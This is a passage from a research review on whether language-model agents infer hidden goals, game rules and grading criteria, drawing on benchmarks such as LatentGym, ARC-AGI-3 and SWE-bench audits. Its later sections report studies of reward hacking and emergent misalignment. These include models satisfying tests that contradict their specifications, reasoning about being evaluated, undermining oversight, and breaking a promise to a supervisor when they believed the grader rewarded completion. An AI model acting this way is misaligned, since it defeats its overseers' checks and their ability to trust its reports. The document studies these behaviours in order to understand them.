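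A model may recognize a famous program and could use its prior knowledge as a shortcut. The prompt in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, therefore describes the program and its documentation as the "only source of truth" about the program's behaviour. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access. Judges flagged 20% to 36% of the attempts by the three stronger models for cheating, mostly by looking up the source code.

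In the main experiment, four representative models spent between 23% and 34% of their actions on running or inspecting the original program. None of the nine models fully reproduced any program. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. These results are from May 2026 and predate several newer generations of models. They don't separate the difficulty of discovering the program's behaviour from the difficulty of writing the code.

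An agent can also learn from an existing system that a stated goal is a bad one. *SLR-Eval* gives agents an early design proposal, the codebase and past proposals, and asks them to find the flaws and suggest revisions. One proposal for Kubernetes, which runs programs on clusters of computers, would have let each application decide how long it could hold scarce processors while waiting for more. Reviewers objected that in Kubernetes, administrators decide how resources are shared, a principle an agent could infer from the rest of the system. The same proposal allowed an application to have several groups of processes, but didn't specify whether one group may start when another can't. An agent may find hints in past designs, but someone still has to make that decision.

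The best of 23 agents, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 0.447 out of 1, and 35.6% of the criteria were met by no agent. The criteria come from the maintainers' reviews, so agents earned no credit for valid criticisms that the reviewers hadn't made, and a low score doesn't always mean poor judgement. The agents did worst on scope, rationale and high-level design, averaging 11.1%. The right answers to such questions depend heavily on what the maintainers want their project to become, and the code is only partial evidence of that.

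## Experiments that withhold the goal, the rules or a shared pattern

When an agent working on a codebase misses a requirement, it is hard to tell whether the agent could have inferred it, because nobody knows exactly how much the codebase reveals about what its maintainers want. Games make a cleaner test because the designer chooses what to withhold and can calculate how soon a careful player would work it out. Several groups have used games to study whether language models can infer hidden task variables when they must, and whether training on one task at a time is enough to teach them to do so.

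### Ten games with one hidden pattern

*LatentGym* (Mittal, Castellani and colleagues, 2026) gives a model ten games in a row that share a hidden pattern. In one version of number guessing, the model has to find a whole number between 1 and 1,000, and after each guess it learns whether the target is higher or lower. The prompt states these rules and the goal, but not that every target in the series is 592, 781 or 926. The model can discover this pattern only by inferring it in context from the earlier games.

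The other six environments are bandits, Wordle, Hangman, Mastermind, word ladders and the secretary problem. In Mastermind, the player has to crack a four-digit code. In word ladders, the player turns one word into another by changing one letter at a time. In the secretary problem, the player sees a series of values and has to accept one without knowing what comes later. The hidden pattern might be that the same arm always pays best, that the digits of every code are in ascending order, or that every word ladder can pass through the same "hub" word.

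Mittal and colleagues use three kinds of prompt. The first doesn't mention a pattern, the second hints that there may be one, and the third gives what they call full information. Despite that label, how much the third prompt reveals varies considerably between games, and in some it leaves part of the pattern hidden. In the three-number game, it reveals that all the targets come from a set of three specific numbers, but not which three. In Mastermind, it only lists examples of possible patterns, while in one version of Wordle it gives the complete rule.

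Evidence for the three-number pattern builds up quickly. In one series, the first four targets were 781, 592, 926 and 592. If the targets were independent draws from 1,000 numbers, the chance of any repeat in four games would be about 0.6%, whereas four draws from a set of three must include a repeat. A player who initially gave a small set a 1% probability should raise it to about 63% after the fourth game. The player can test the idea by opening with 592 instead of 500. This still splits the range roughly in half, and if there were no pattern, it would lengthen the search by less than a tenth of a guess on average.

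However, a model can score well without noticing the pattern. A player who finds the target on guess $t$ earns $1 - 0.02t$. Binary search, which halves the remaining range with each guess, takes about nine guesses on average and earns 0.82 per game, or 8.2 over the series. A player who knew all three numbers from the start would average 1.67 guesses and earn 9.7, so noticing the pattern adds at most 1.5 points.

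### How frontier models missed the patterns

Mittal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all of which newer models have since overtaken. When the prompt didn't mention a pattern, the models often played every game as if it were the first. In the three-number game, Claude kept opening with 500 and repeating the same binary search. It still earned 8.4 points over ten games, so ignoring the pattern lowered its score only a little. GPT-4o did the same even when the prompt hinted at a pattern.

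When given a hint, models sometimes identified a pattern but didn't use it. In another version of the number-guessing game, the targets all came from a narrow part of a range of about 10,000 numbers. Before the tenth game, Gemini identified that the earlier targets ran from 1,461 to 2,278, but it then guessed 5,365, the middle of the full range.

A hint can also mislead. In one version of the secretary problem, the highest value was always above 0.6 and all the others were below 0.6, but the hint suggested a pattern in the position of the maximum. Claude listed the positions of the earlier winners and found no pattern. In the ninth game the first value was 0.70, and Claude passed it over, although every winning value on its list was above 0.6. Mittal and colleagues count this as a failure to recognize the pattern, which it was, but the hint had directed Claude's attention to the positions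 instead of the values.

Fuller prompts sometimes lowered the models' totals. In a secretary problem where the maximum came one place later with each game, GPT-4o's total fell from 5.93 with the hint to 2.21 with the description, because it often accepted a value too early. Gemini's total over five word ladders fell from 4.85 to 2.63. It focused on finding the hub word, which the prompt mentioned but didn't name, and tried some moves that broke the rules.

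GPT-4o made a different mistake when the targets came from two separate ranges. It correctly inferred that the next target was probably between 2,501 and 3,000 or between 5,900 and 6,399. It guessed 2,750, learned that the target was higher, and jumped to the upper range, although 2,751 to 3,000 was still possible. The target was 2,805, and GPT-4o used all 30 guesses and earned nothing. Knowing the pattern had led it to abandon binary search, which would have found the target in about 13 guesses without using the pattern.

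Chance may explain much of the difference in some of these comparisons. In a bandit game where the best button alternated between red and purple, Claude earned 6.65 with the hint and 4.31 with the fuller prompt. The fuller prompt included the fact that the best colour changed predictably, but not which colours were involved. In the second game, Claude happened to pick purple correctly in the run with the hint, while in the other run it picked yellow and learned only that this was wrong. Mittal and colleagues found that fuller prompts hurt in four environments, but they ran each condition only five times. Their transcripts are convincing evidence that such failures happen, but weaker evidence of how often they happen.

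### Training on series and on single games

Mittal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Single-task RL rewarded it for one isolated game at a time. Cross-task RL had it play series of ten games with a shared pattern and rewarded it for the total, so that what it learned in an early game could help it in later ones. Both kinds of training used the prompt with the vague hint. The table gives the average total over ten games, first for patterns used in training and then for a new pattern in the same environment.

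| Environment | Cross-task RL | Single-task RL | Untrained | New pattern: cross-task | New pattern: single-task | New pattern: untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number guessing | 5.78 | 3.36 | 2.23 | 6.11 | 4.03 | 2.82 |
| Mastermind | 7.13 | 5.12 | 4.32 | 4.29 | 3.48 | 3.46 |
| Hangman | 6.48 | 5.53 | 3.47 | 6.84 | 5.90 | 5.54 |
| Word ladder | 9.20 | 8.80 | 5.35 | 9.35 | 9.25 | 7.42 |
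| Secretary problem | 7.60 | 7.07 | 4.58 | 4.31 | 4.43 | 4.33 |
| Wordle | 6.23 | 3.26 | 2.54 | 5.07 | 3.07 | 2.13 |

Cross-task RL did best on every set of training patterns and on five of the six new ones. The scores within a series suggest that its advantage arises after the first game. In number guessing, the reported gains imply that both trained models scored about 0.35 in the first game. By the tenth, the cross-task model scored 0.63 and the single-task model 0.31.

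It is unclear whether the model has learned to infer patterns. Its total of 5.78 is well below the roughly 8 that restarting a binary search in every game would earn on these patterns. It evidently failed at the basic game fairly often, so part of its improvement may come from playing more reliably as the transcript gets longer. A model trained on isolated games never had to handle a long record of earlier ones. That model was also given the hint about a pattern across games when there was only one game to play, so it would have lost nothing by learning to ignore the hint.

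The amount of practice also differed. Each training step included 2,560 games in cross-task training and 256 in single-task training, although both used 256 separately scored rollouts. Variety seems to matter too. When Mittal and colleagues mixed four environments in training, single-task RL reached 6.73 on number guessing, compared with 6.28 for training on series of number-guessing games alone and 7.92 for training on series drawn from all four environments.

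To separate collecting evidence from using it, Mittal and colleagues had one model play the first few games and another take over with the full transcript. If changing only the first player raises the later scores, the new first player must have left a more useful record. Comparing the later scores of different second players after the same first player shows how well each uses the same record.

In number guessing, a second player with cross-task training scored 13% to 30% more than one with single-task training, depending on when it took over and who had played first. Changing the first player made a difference of 1% to 17%. In Hangman, the first player mattered more, with a difference of 20% to 62%. One likely reason is that a player who loses never sees the whole word, so a better first player reveals more whole words to the second. "Exploration" in this test can therefore include winning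 early games.

The test doesn't completely isolate the use of evidence either. It used the models trained on four environments, and in number guessing the model with cross-task training was already ahead in the first game, by roughly 0.69 to 0.59. A second player may score more because it plays each game better, even if it makes no more use of the record.

For a stricter test of generality, Mittal and colleagues trained a model on series of games from three environments and tested it on the fourth, which it had never played, repeating this for each of the four. Its total score was higher than the untrained model's every time, by an average of 14%: 3.57 against 2.97 in number guessing, 5.65 against 4.68 in Hangman, 5.15 against 4.58 in word ladders, and 4.84 against 4.76 in the secretary problem. They didn't compare it with a model trained on isolated games from the same three environments,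 so we can't tell whether training on series was necessary. In number guessing, its scores still fell by 9% between the first game and the last. The results are only weak evidence for a general skill of adapting to hidden patterns.

Another result favours withholding information during training. Some models received the right answer after every training game, even if they had lost, while others received only their score. The models trained without the answers did better in tests that withheld them, averaging 8.90 points against 8.43, and slightly better even in tests that revealed them, at 9.04 against 8.94. A model that always receives the answer gains less from learning to play without it.

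### Several attempts at the same task

Training on isolated tasks can teach exploration if the hidden variable matters for long enough within each task. In *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) trained models on bandits with 50 pulls per episode. The model saw the reward for each pull, so it could use information from the first few pulls during the rest of the episode. This is ordinary RL on one episode at a time, but it provides everything that the bandit agents in classic meta-RL needed to learn to explore.

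Before this training, the models settled on an arm too early. Given ten arms, Gemma 2 models with 9 and 27 billion parameters tried only about 65% of them, and few new ones after the tenth pull. The 2-billion-parameter model tried 40% and tended to repeat whichever action occurred most often in its context, even when that action gave low rewards. The largest model reasoned correctly about what to do 87% of the time, but in 64% of those cases it then chose the arm that had given the best rewards so far. Training with reward increased exploration and narrowed this gap between reasoning and action, although exploration was still not optimal.

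Training therefore encourages an agent to gather information only if the reward covers the period in which that information is useful. If what the agent learns in one attempt helps only in the next, scoring each attempt separately gives it no incentive to gather that information.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, tested this with a method called ORBIT. They trained Qwen3 models on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and blackjack, then tested them on mazes and Mastermind, which were not used in training. The model had three attempts at each task and earned a point for every success. Ordinary RL used the same training games but rewarded single attempts.

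The prompts state the rules and the goal, and that the task stays the same from one attempt to the next. Only the details of the instance are hidden, such as the map, the code or the opponent's habits in rock-paper-scissors. The table gives the success rates of the 8-billion-parameter model on its third attempt.

| Unseen game | Untrained | Ordinary RL | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
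| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

The difference is largest in Mastermind, where each attempt allows only three guesses. That is seldom enough to find the code, so a player has to use clues from earlier attempts. Ordinary RL did not encourage this, and the resulting model did slightly worse than the untrained one. In the maze, much of the benefit came from ordinary training. After a failed first attempt, the untrained model visited 1.6 new positions in its second attempt, compared with 4.1 for the model trained with ordinary RL and 4.7 for the ORBIT model. Lin and colleagues also report that the 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2 on the two test games.

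These results are better evidence of transfer than *LatentGym*'s results on held-out games, because Lin and colleagues included the comparison with ordinary RL. But they cover only two small games, whose prompts tell the model to learn from earlier attempts.

### When nothing about the task is hidden

Jiang and colleagues used their three-attempt method, LaMer, to train a smaller model, Qwen3-4B. LaMer credits each action with rewards from later attempts as well as the current one. A success in the next attempt counts 0.6 times as much as a success in the current attempt, and a success two attempts later counts 0.36 times as much. The best ordinary method used the same number of attempts for each update but trained on each attempt independently.

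| Environment | Training | Success within 1 attempt | Within 2 | Within 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | Ordinary RL | 52.0% | 54.9% | 55.1% |
| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1% | 66.4% | 74.4% |
| Sokoban | Ordinary RL | 41.6% | 43.6% | 44.1% |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4% | 52.0% | 55.9% |
| WebShop | Ordinary RL | 73.4% | 74.6% | 75.2% |
| WebShop | LaMer | 67.8% | 84.4% | 89.1% |

In MineSweeper, the LaMer agent did worse on its first attempt than the agent trained with ordinary RL, but made up for it later. When the first attempt failed, the second succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 6% for ordinary RL. Under LaMer's own objective, its agent's expected return was 0.441 + 0.6 × 0.223 + 0.36 × 0.080 = 0.60, while the ordinary RL agent would have got 0.54.

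The LaMer agent may have improved at Minesweeper by using its first attempt to find out where the mines were. This would not explain why its success rate also rose in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. The player sees the whole board, the rules never change, and every attempt begins from the same position, so there is no hidden state to discover.

The agent may instead have been uncertain how to use the information it had. The solution to a Sokoban puzzle follows from the board, but a small model can't always work it out, and a failed attempt rules out one plan. Ghosh and colleagues' agent likewise ruled out wrong labels for pictures of clothing, although it could see each picture in full.

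A second possibility is that the agent simply varied its attempts. Jiang and colleagues found that ordinary RL made the model's behaviour more uniform, while LaMer preserved more of its original variety. Trying a different plan after a failure can succeed where repeating the failed one would not, even if the agent has learned nothing from the failure.

The reward for the next attempt also trains the agent to write useful reflections on its failures. When Jiang and colleagues let the agent keep only the record of its earlier attempts, without the reflections, its success rate in Sokoban fell from 55.9% to 34.8%, lower than with ordinary RL. In MineSweeper it fell only from 74.4% to 69.5%. This fits the fact that a record of a MineSweeper game contains new facts about the board. In Sokoban, the player could have predicted the result of each move, so a diagnosis of the mistake helps more than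 a record of the moves. Keeping the reflections and discarding the record worked best in both games, with success rates of 80.5% in MineSweeper and 56.4% in Sokoban.

An agent can therefore improve over several attempts without inferring a hidden part of its task. Better planning, more varied attempts and useful reflections probably account for some of the gain in MineSweeper too. The training also carried over to related tasks. After practising four kinds of household chore in a text-based simulation, the LaMer agent completed 81.0% of tasks of one new kind and 50.2% of another, while an agent trained with ordinary RL completed 58.1% and 36.0%.

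LaMer's advantage in Sokoban may depend on the experimental setup. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran LaMer as a baseline in *MAGE* and found that it did slightly worse than ordinary RL in Sokoban (68.8% against 71.9%) and clearly worse in WebShop (70.3% against 79.7%). They used the same base model as Jiang and colleagues but, unlike them, let it reason at length before acting. A model that already thinks through its plan may gain less from reflecting on it afterwards.

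In two of the games in *MAGE*, the hidden variable is the strategy of an opponent, which stays fixed for three episodes. The reward for each episode is the improvement on the last one, so apart from discounting, the total is

$$R_1 + (R_2 - R_1) + (R_3 - R_2) = R_3.$$

Only the final episode's result counts, and the agent can use the first two to probe its opponent. In noughts and crosses, the trained agent succeeded 67.2% of the time, compared with 60.2% for LaMer and 41.4% for the best ordinary RL method. In a simplified form of poker, the trained agent and ordinary RL both reached 65.6%. The untrained model had already reached 64.8%, so there was little to gain from learning about the opponent.

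### Games without instructions

Unlike the experiments described so far, ARC-AGI-3, a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives the model neither the rules nor the goal of each game. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. According to the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), language models learn from the prompt only that they are playing a game and that their "goal is to win". The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and tried to make each game unlike existing ones.

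The goal and the dynamics are therefore both hidden, as in the main version of XLand-MiniGrid. A player learns that it has reached the goal when the level ends. It is unlikely to do so by luck, because the designers' standard was that random play should solve a level at most once in 10,000 tries. The player has to guess the goal from how the objects look and behave, and then test the guess. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far, so a whole game resembles a meta-RL trial.

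The score depends on the number of actions that affect the game, and reasoning is not counted. If people typically need 10 actions for a level, a model that takes 20 gets $(10/20)^2$, or 25% of the credit, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) reports launch scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for frontier AI. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the games that at least two of them completed, so the human score doesn't mean that a typical person can solve every game. Among the models, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 0.50%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.40% and GPT-5.4 at 0.20%.

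By September 2026, a model could solve nearly all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in a second harness that uses the provider's context management. Both figures are for the 55 semi-private games, which the public can't play.

The standard harness is the same for all models. It gives the model everything it needs to solve the game, but only what the model writes in its visible notes carries over to later turns. The second harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, in a form that outsiders can't read. When the conversation becomes too long, this harness condenses the earlier part.

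The 37-point difference must come from how well the model keeps and reuses what it has worked out, because the games withhold the same information in both harnesses. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort, while in the standard harness its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. In the games it solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter, perhaps because it didn't have to work out the same things again.

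Poor memory may explain some of the failures in March as well. In one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University built to help models search their earlier observations. In another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. A low score on a test of inference can therefore mean that the model never found the rules, or that it found them but didn't retain them.

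With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded. But a frontier model that figures out how a game works now tends to solve it about as efficiently as a person.

The comparison counts only actions, and a model can reason between them with no limit on length. The people in the tests had no scratch pad, while Astra kept notes on positions, rules and unfinished plans in its own shorthand, such as "extend8 to3" for lengthening one of the mechanisms on the screen.

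ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence. It points out that the games have a narrow format and deterministic rules, and that both the rules and the goals are closed-ended. The same action in the same state always has the same effect, and there is always one definite way to win. A user's preferences may be less predictable or definite, and they may change during a conversation. Astra's score shows that a model can infer a goal that a designer has built into a small world, but not that it can infer a person's unstated goal.

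### What the results show about training

Astra's success shows that a language model can infer hidden goals and rules, at least in games like these. How a model learns to do this is much less clear, because OpenAI does not publish its training data.

The technical paper reports that when the foundation tested Gemini 3 Deep Think on an earlier ARC benchmark, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's own colour code, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta. The prompt had not mentioned the code or the benchmark's name, so the training data had probably included many such puzzles. The paper warns that a developer could also generate millions of puzzles and train on them, which would leave a model with little to work out during a test. ARC Prize keeps most of its games private and intends its official scores for systems without special preparation, but outsiders can't check what a model was trained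 on.

In ARC Prize's view, training on thousands of similar games would undermine the result. In this report, such training would count as meta-RL, and Astra would resemble AdA, which trained on a vast number of XLand tasks.

Alternatively, the skill may have come from tasks with clear instructions. An agent that spends hours on one software problem forms many hypotheses about code it has never seen, tests them and discards the wrong ones. This happens within one episode, so the final reward can encourage it, as it did in the 50-pull bandits of Schmied and colleagues. The habit might carry over to games without instructions. Pretraining on descriptions of how people solve puzzles may also help.

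In the experiments, small models of 4 to 14 billion parameters usually learn more from a series of related games or attempts than from isolated ones, when information from one is useful in the next. The experiments don't establish whether a much larger model with far more varied training needs such series, so they don't establish which of these explanations is right. To find out, a developer would have to train two large models on the same tasks, link the tasks into series for only one of them, and test both on games that neither had seen.

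## The unstated grading rule and the goals that training may teach

A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover the game's goal. A coding agent knows roughly what it should achieve, but not what the hidden tests will check. This hardly matters if the tests check exactly what the instruction asks for. In three audits of widely used software problems, OpenAI has examined how often the tests do this.

### What the audits found

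SWE-bench takes its problems from GitHub issues that developers have already resolved, and its hidden tests from the developers' fixes. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed a random sample of 1,699 problems. They flagged 38.3% for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the sample but called this filter probably overzealous, since an objection from any one of a problem's three reviewers was enough to remove it. If each reviewer wrongly objected to 10% of sound problems, independently of the others, the filter would discard 27% of the sound ones.

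In one problem, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn reports that a function ignores its `copy` option. An agent could reasonably make the option work, but the hidden test requires a deprecation warning whose exact wording the developers chose in a discussion the agent can't read. Whoever wrote the test had one particular fix in mind, much as the designer in inverse reward design has one situation in mind.

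SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that passed this review. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, which covered 138 of these problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5% the tests required particular implementation details, in 18.8% they checked functionality that the description didn't mention, and 5.1% had other flaws.

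The 61.1% and the 59.4% aren't comparable, because the first comes from a random sample of the unfiltered benchmark and the second from the quarter of the filtered benchmark on which a strong model kept failing, where we would expect more flawed tests. The 59.4% amounts to 82 of the 138 problems that OpenAI audited, or 16% of the 500 in the filtered benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362.

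One of the 82 is a request to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs so that it reads the type hints in the code. The request is clear, but the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so an agent that does the job with a differently named function fails. Asking the user wouldn't help, because a user who wants better diagrams has no reason to know the name.

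Pretraining sometimes does help. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a Django parameter that the problem didn't mention. In its reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from Django's release notes and wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior."

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a third audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose description calls for one space while the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instruction fails. Other tests let incomplete fixes pass, which reviewers chose as the main flaw in 9.4% of the tasks.

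These benchmarks are for evaluation, but developers build training tasks from GitHub in much the same way. If those tasks have similar flaws, training will penalize some correct work where the tests are too strict and reward some incomplete work where they are too lax. The audits don't show how common such flaws are in the companies' private training tasks.

### Learning about graders without seeing a score

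Suppose many training tasks ask an agent to retire an old option in a program, without saying whether the program should warn people who still use it. The tests require a warning in 80% of these tasks and forbid one in the other 20%. Attempts that add a warning pass four times as often as attempts that don't, so the training algorithm makes the agent more likely to add one. Eventually the agent adds warnings in projects it has never seen, having learned something about graders even though no score ever appeared in its context.

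It can also learn when to expect which grader. If the projects that require warnings usually keep a list of deprecated features, the agent can learn to look for such a list. In general, training favours the behaviour $\tau$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_g p_{\text{train}}(g \mid x, o)\, R_g(\tau),$$

where $g$ is a grading rule, $x$ the instruction, $o$ what the agent has observed, and $R_g(\tau)$ the reward that rule $g$ gives to $\tau$. The probability $p_{\text{train}}$ is how often each rule went with such instructions and observations in training. The agent need not calculate any of this or have a concept of a grader. A habit of adding warnings in certain kinds of project earns the same reward.

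An RL² agent that added a warning and received 0 could leave the warning out in its next episode, and so learn the rule for this project. The coding agent can't do this, so it will go on adding warnings in the 20% of projects whose tests forbid them, unless something in the project reveals the rule. It resembles Wang and colleagues' bandit network without the reward input, except that it has more cues. Even a phrase in the prompt, such as *LHAW*'s mention of an auto-grader, could trigger its learned expectations.

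### The argument from stated tasks

Someone might argue that an agent with a hidden task has to learn to find out what earns reward and then pursue it, whereas training teaches language-model agents to follow instructions, because they receive their tasks in words. If this were right, it would be reassuring, because an agent that does what people ask seems safer than one that looks for reward wherever it can get it.

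The premise about hidden tasks is only partly true. Agents in classic meta-RL do learn to use their rewards, but they look for the kinds of reward they met in training, as Nikulin and colleagues found with unfamiliar types of goal. We can also describe a cheetah that has inferred a target speed of 1.5 as trying to run at that speed, using reward as evidence of the target, rather than as trying to get reward. Distinguishing the two would require a case where the goal and the reward favor different behavior, and those benchmarks contain none.

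A language-model agent's prompt more or less states the goal but often omits the grading rule. Even with a clear bug report, an agent can get more reward by anticipating what the tests will check.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Training reinforces whatever scores well, and following the instruction scores well only when the grader agrees with it. Suppose the grader and the instruction agree in 95% of tasks. An agent that always follows the instruction can pass at most that 95%. An agent that recognizes the other 5%, and satisfies the tests instead, can pass every task, so training favours it. If the 5% look like all the other tasks, no agent can recognize them, and following the instruction is the best available policy. The result therefore depends on whether the agent can detect the disagreement. A visible test that contradicts the description is an obvious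 clue, while the missing name `get_annotation` leaves almost no clue unless the model remembers the original fix.

In the 95% of tasks where instruction and grader agree, an agent that follows the instruction and one that follows the grader do the same thing and get the same score. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that training therefore can't penalize the agent that follows the grader. For the same reason, it can't specifically favour that agent. Stated tasks give a model much practice in reading instructions, but they don't determine what it will do when an instruction and a grader conflict.

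### When the tests contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) deliberately creates such conflicts by altering the tests of existing programming problems so that no correct solution can pass. For example, a specification might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers while a test requires it to reject 7. The prompt gives the specification priority over the tests, so an agent that passes must have violated its instructions.

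GPT-5 passed 76% of the problems adapted from SWE-bench Verified that had one altered answer and 54% of those that had two contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the shorter, self-contained problems that had one altered answer. Agents passed impossible problems more often when the original versions were easy, so desperation over hard tasks doesn't explain the results.

The wording of the prompt had large effects. The loosest prompt told the agent to follow the specification and also to pass all tests, which was impossible. The strictest told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. On the shorter problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under the loosest prompt to 1% under the strictest, and o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. On the SWE-bench problems, Zhong and colleagues also let agents end the attempt by flagging the task for a person. This lowered GPT-5's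 rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 and o3 behaved more as if passing tests was a default that a sufficiently explicit instruction could usually override, since models set on passing regardless would have ignored the flag.

The agents in these experiments could read the tests and make up to ten submissions, with a report on the failed tests after each, so they received something close to a reward within the attempt. Most coding agents in training don't get this. Allowing several submissions raised the rate from 33% to 38%, averaged over the models. Hiding the tests reduced it almost to zero, but this doesn't show that the agents' aims had changed, since they no longer knew what they had to satisfy.

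A test that contradicts a description may also be good evidence of what a project's maintainers want. Claude Opus 4.1 defended one of its changes as preserving compatibility with older versions, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had misunderstood the task or invented an excuse. The models are now more than a year old, and because the experiment measures only the behavior of finished models, it can't identify which part of their training caused that behavior.

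### Telling the model that the behaviour is acceptable

Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of what else models learn when training rewards such behaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarizes its results. Models that learned to hack coding tasks also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and tried to undermine oversight. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in unrelated settings. But when the training prompt described reward hacking as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still learned to hack and the broader misalignment did not appear.

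The extra sentence in the prompt changes how the instruction relates to the grader, but it doesn't change the grader or the rewarded behaviour. Without that sentence, the model earns reward by doing something it has reason to think its developers don't want. The sentence allows the behaviour, so the reward no longer conflicts with the instruction. Stating part of a grading rule can therefore affect what a model learns about itself and its developers, even if it makes no difference to the score.

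Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, on 103 problems with incorrect tests. In one inoculation prompt, they told the model that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". They averaged ten measures of broader misalignment, including two from scenarios where the model could blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Models that learned to hack without inoculation scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculated models also learned to hack, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that never did. The system prompt included hints about how to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how readily a model would discover how to cheat without them.

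They then tried to teach the model the same idea beforehand by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to speak well of reward hacking and defended its view when challenged. But after the same reinforcement learning, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than with no inoculation. Documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical opinions did lead models that had learned to hack to hold those opinions. Jose and Stastny conclude that the documents could create a new association but couldn't override the existing one between hacking and misalignment. This suggests that a model's stated opinion of a grader doesn't reliably predict how training with that grader will change the model.

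Inoculation prompting doesn't always work. Jose and Stastny cite another replication, in which Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit on the models they tested. Anthropic reports that longer training weakened the effect in some cases. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind contextual triggers, so a model may pass ordinary tests and still misbehave in particular contexts.

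*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a more systematic way to state the grading rule. Each training prompt carries a label describing how the output will be evaluated, and the model is meant to learn how good behaviour changes with the label. Inoculation tries to prevent training with a flawed grader from affecting later behaviour, whereas this method tries to use that effect, so that what the model learns under weak evaluation carries over to stricter evaluation. So far, only two small proof-of-concept experiments support it.

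### Models that reason about their graders

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a March 2026 post for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied part of o3's training that came before any safety training. They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario in the prompt. Over this part of training, metagaming became more common in tests of both capabilities and alignment. In the alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model said that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this training had included no alignment environments. In one test, metagaming increased while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the increase wasn't just a result of longer reasoning.

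The model showed no sign of the malicious personas associated with emergent misalignment, and successful reward hacking remained rare during this part of training. Training can therefore increase how much a model reasons about graders even while successful reward hacking stays rare.

Thinking about a grader doesn't prove that the grader affects what the model does. Højmark and colleagues tested this by changing what a model believes. They trained one copy on documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If documents described only the grader, a well-meaning model might infer that its developers wanted the same thing. Opposing the two removes this explanation. For a behaviour $f$, the measure is

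$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f),$$

where $R$ is how often the model shows $f$, $G_f$ means that the grader favours $f$, and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the developer favours the alternative.

In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but needs the tool to complete its task. A late checkpoint (a saved version) from the same o3 training broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed that the grader rewarded completion, and 9% if it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were much closer, at 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the large change came from learning that the grader rewarded honesty.

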